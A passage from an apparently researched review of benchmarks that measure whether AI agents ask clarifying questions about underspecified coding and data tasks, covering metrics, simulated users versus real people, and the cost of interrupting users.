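The instructions strongly affected how often agents asked. When the prompt simply allowed one question, agents asked in at least 94% of the tasks with an unclear target, but also in 51% to 100% of the complete tasks. When the prompt warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions, they asked in at most 8% of the complete tasks. With that warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked in 94% of the tasks with an unclear target, but GPT-5.4 asked in only 33%. When the scoring measure was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked.

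*Ambig-DS* concludes that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. This is too strong for tasks with unclear targets, where both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came close to ideal behaviour under the stricter prompt. The conclusion fits tasks with a missing scoring measure better. Even there, not asking was partly reasonable, because the prompt told agents to ask only if they couldn't solve the task from what they had, and a guess usually did little harm.

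### Writing the right questions in advance

Success rates don't show whether an agent asked about the right thing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes human-written questions that a model should ask. Two doctoral students took programming-contest problems and deleted one to three details from each. For each missing detail, they wrote a key question and took its answer from the deleted text. They worked separately, then checked each other's work to make sure that the edited problem read naturally, the missing detail couldn't be worked out from the remaining text, and the answer restored the original meaning. This produced 419 tasks.

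In each round, the model either asks one question or writes its code. If GPT-4o judges that the question matches a key question, the model receives the prepared answer. Otherwise, it learns that there is no ambiguity on that point. The main measure gives more credit for asking key questions early:

score = [sum of hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [highest possible sum for the same number of questions]

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a new key question and 0 otherwise. If a task has two gaps and the model asks an irrelevant question and then a key one, the sum is 1 / log₂ 3 = 0.63, the highest possible sum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and the score is 0.39. But a model that asks about one of three gaps and then stops gets a perfect 1, because the highest possible sum for a single question is also 1. Fang and colleagues use a second measure, based on the number of rounds, that penalises stopping early.

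The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored only 0.30 on the main measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, although the tasks had about 1.65 gaps each. Even when the models could ask questions, their solve rates were 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points lower than with the complete text. GPT-5, for example, solved 41.1% of the problems instead of 52.5%.

Some of the missed questions may not have been necessary. In one published example, a program handles a stack of 100 cards, and the students deleted a sentence saying that the stack never runs out. The remaining text allows at most 100 operations, so a reader can infer that there will always be a card to remove. The faulty program started with an empty stack, which contradicts the text rather than filling a gap in it. In another example, the students deleted a sample answer from a problem that still asks for the shortest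 palindrome. Two people cross-checked the edits but evidently missed some gaps that the remaining text could settle. A better test would be to give the edited problems to programmers who hadn't seen the originals, similar to the blind solutions Dan and colleagues used to check their repairs to SWE-Bench Pro.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. For instance, "sort the list" became "organize the list". Three senior engineers checked that each version required an assumption, sounded plausible and had suitable prepared answers. They discarded or rewrote about 12% of the versions. A script then simulated the user by matching keywords in the agent's questions to the prepared answers.

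The best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95.1% of the missing details and needed about 1.5 rounds for each on average. CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5%. The high scores may be partly due to some of the gaps being obvious. The full text of one task is "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." Requests like this also help explain why GPT-4o's pass rate was 89.02% with clarified tasks but 8.94% with ambiguous ones. The difference reflects how much the edits removed, so it is a poor measure of how much ordinary vagueness lowers pass rates.

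### Real omissions and real users

All these benchmarks remove or blur information that someone had written down, but real users also leave out things they never thought to write down. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of their tasks sounded compared with questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The tasks averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the questions 4.25, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the wording is realistic, but it doesn't show that programmers leave out the same details. Researchers could test that by collecting first requests from real users and recording what those users had to add later.

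The simulated users are also unusually well informed. In LHAW, the simulated user knows exactly which details are missing and can quote them from the original task. A real person may not have decided yet, may misunderstand the question, or may be unavailable. *Ambig-DS* acknowledges that its source of answers is idealised because it is always available and truthful. However, that source answers only one question, whereas a real conversation could continue.

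Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark with 451 people. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, while people might begin with just "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer.

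Better instructions may not easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. A fixed correction to the scores therefore wouldn't work.

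Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. Their participants also role-played from written instructions, so they too knew what they were supposed to want, and the findings don't cover users who are still making up their minds. For benchmarks like LHAW, a reasonable check would be to have people answer the agents' questions on a smaller set of tasks and see whether the ranking of models stays the same.

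### What a question costs

A question interrupts the user and delays the work. To test whether agents take this into account, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. Each row covers 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, and the gain is the increase in average progress through the task over the 39.3% reached without a user.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
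| Busy executive, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent adapted sensibly to the description of the user, but extra questions soon helped less. With no description, it asked 62 more questions and gained 6.6 points compared with when the user was described as an executive. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points.

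Pu and colleagues also divide each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. This favours models that rarely ask. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the best gain per question, but its success rate rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. The measure counts questions but does not estimate the burden of an interruption or the harm of a failure. The researchers leave those estimates for later work.

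A simple rule would be to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of that mistake and c is the cost of asking. If a wrong guess would waste an hour of the user's time and a question takes five minutes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1 in 12, or about 8%. If correcting the guess takes only ten minutes, that threshold rises to 50%. The rule assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake, which the results above suggest is often untrue.

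Benchmarks also differ in how they count questions. An agent that asks about the sort order and the file format in one message does well on ClarEval, which counts rounds. LHAW's judge treats such a combined question as a fault because the user may answer only part of it. ClarifyCodeBench doesn't allow combined questions. A model could therefore rank differently on the three benchmarks without changing how it asks. Measuring how long people take to answer would help show which approach takes them less effort.

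### When to ask and when to rewrite

Rewriting the task is usually better than answering questions about it when many people or models will do the same task. If 100 annotators each ask a question that takes two minutes to answer, the answers take more than three hours, while adding a sentence to the instructions might take ten minutes. Rewriting also gives everyone the same information. In a benchmark meant to measure coding skill, letting models ask questions would make their scores depend on their willingness to ask as well as their skill.

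A complete request may also be easier to use than the same information spread over a conversation. When Fang and colleagues gave models all the key questions and answers at the start, the models still did slightly worse than with the original text. An agent that receives an answer could restate the full task before continuing, though this study didn't test whether that helps.

Asking is better than writing a more careful request when nobody could have foreseen the gap. Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare the April payroll, and the agent finds two attendance files with different totals. The manager had no reason to say which file to use, and covering every such possibility in the request would take longer than answering one question. Asking is also generally better for one-off tasks, since nobody else will benefit from a more careful request.

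The agent should first check whether it can find the answer itself, for example by looking at which file the March payroll used. If it can't, asking makes most sense before a step that is hard to undo, such as paying the staff. For a draft that the manager will review anyway, the agent could choose the more likely file and state the assumption at the top. This takes the manager almost no effort, yet the agents in *Ambig-DS* hardly ever did it.
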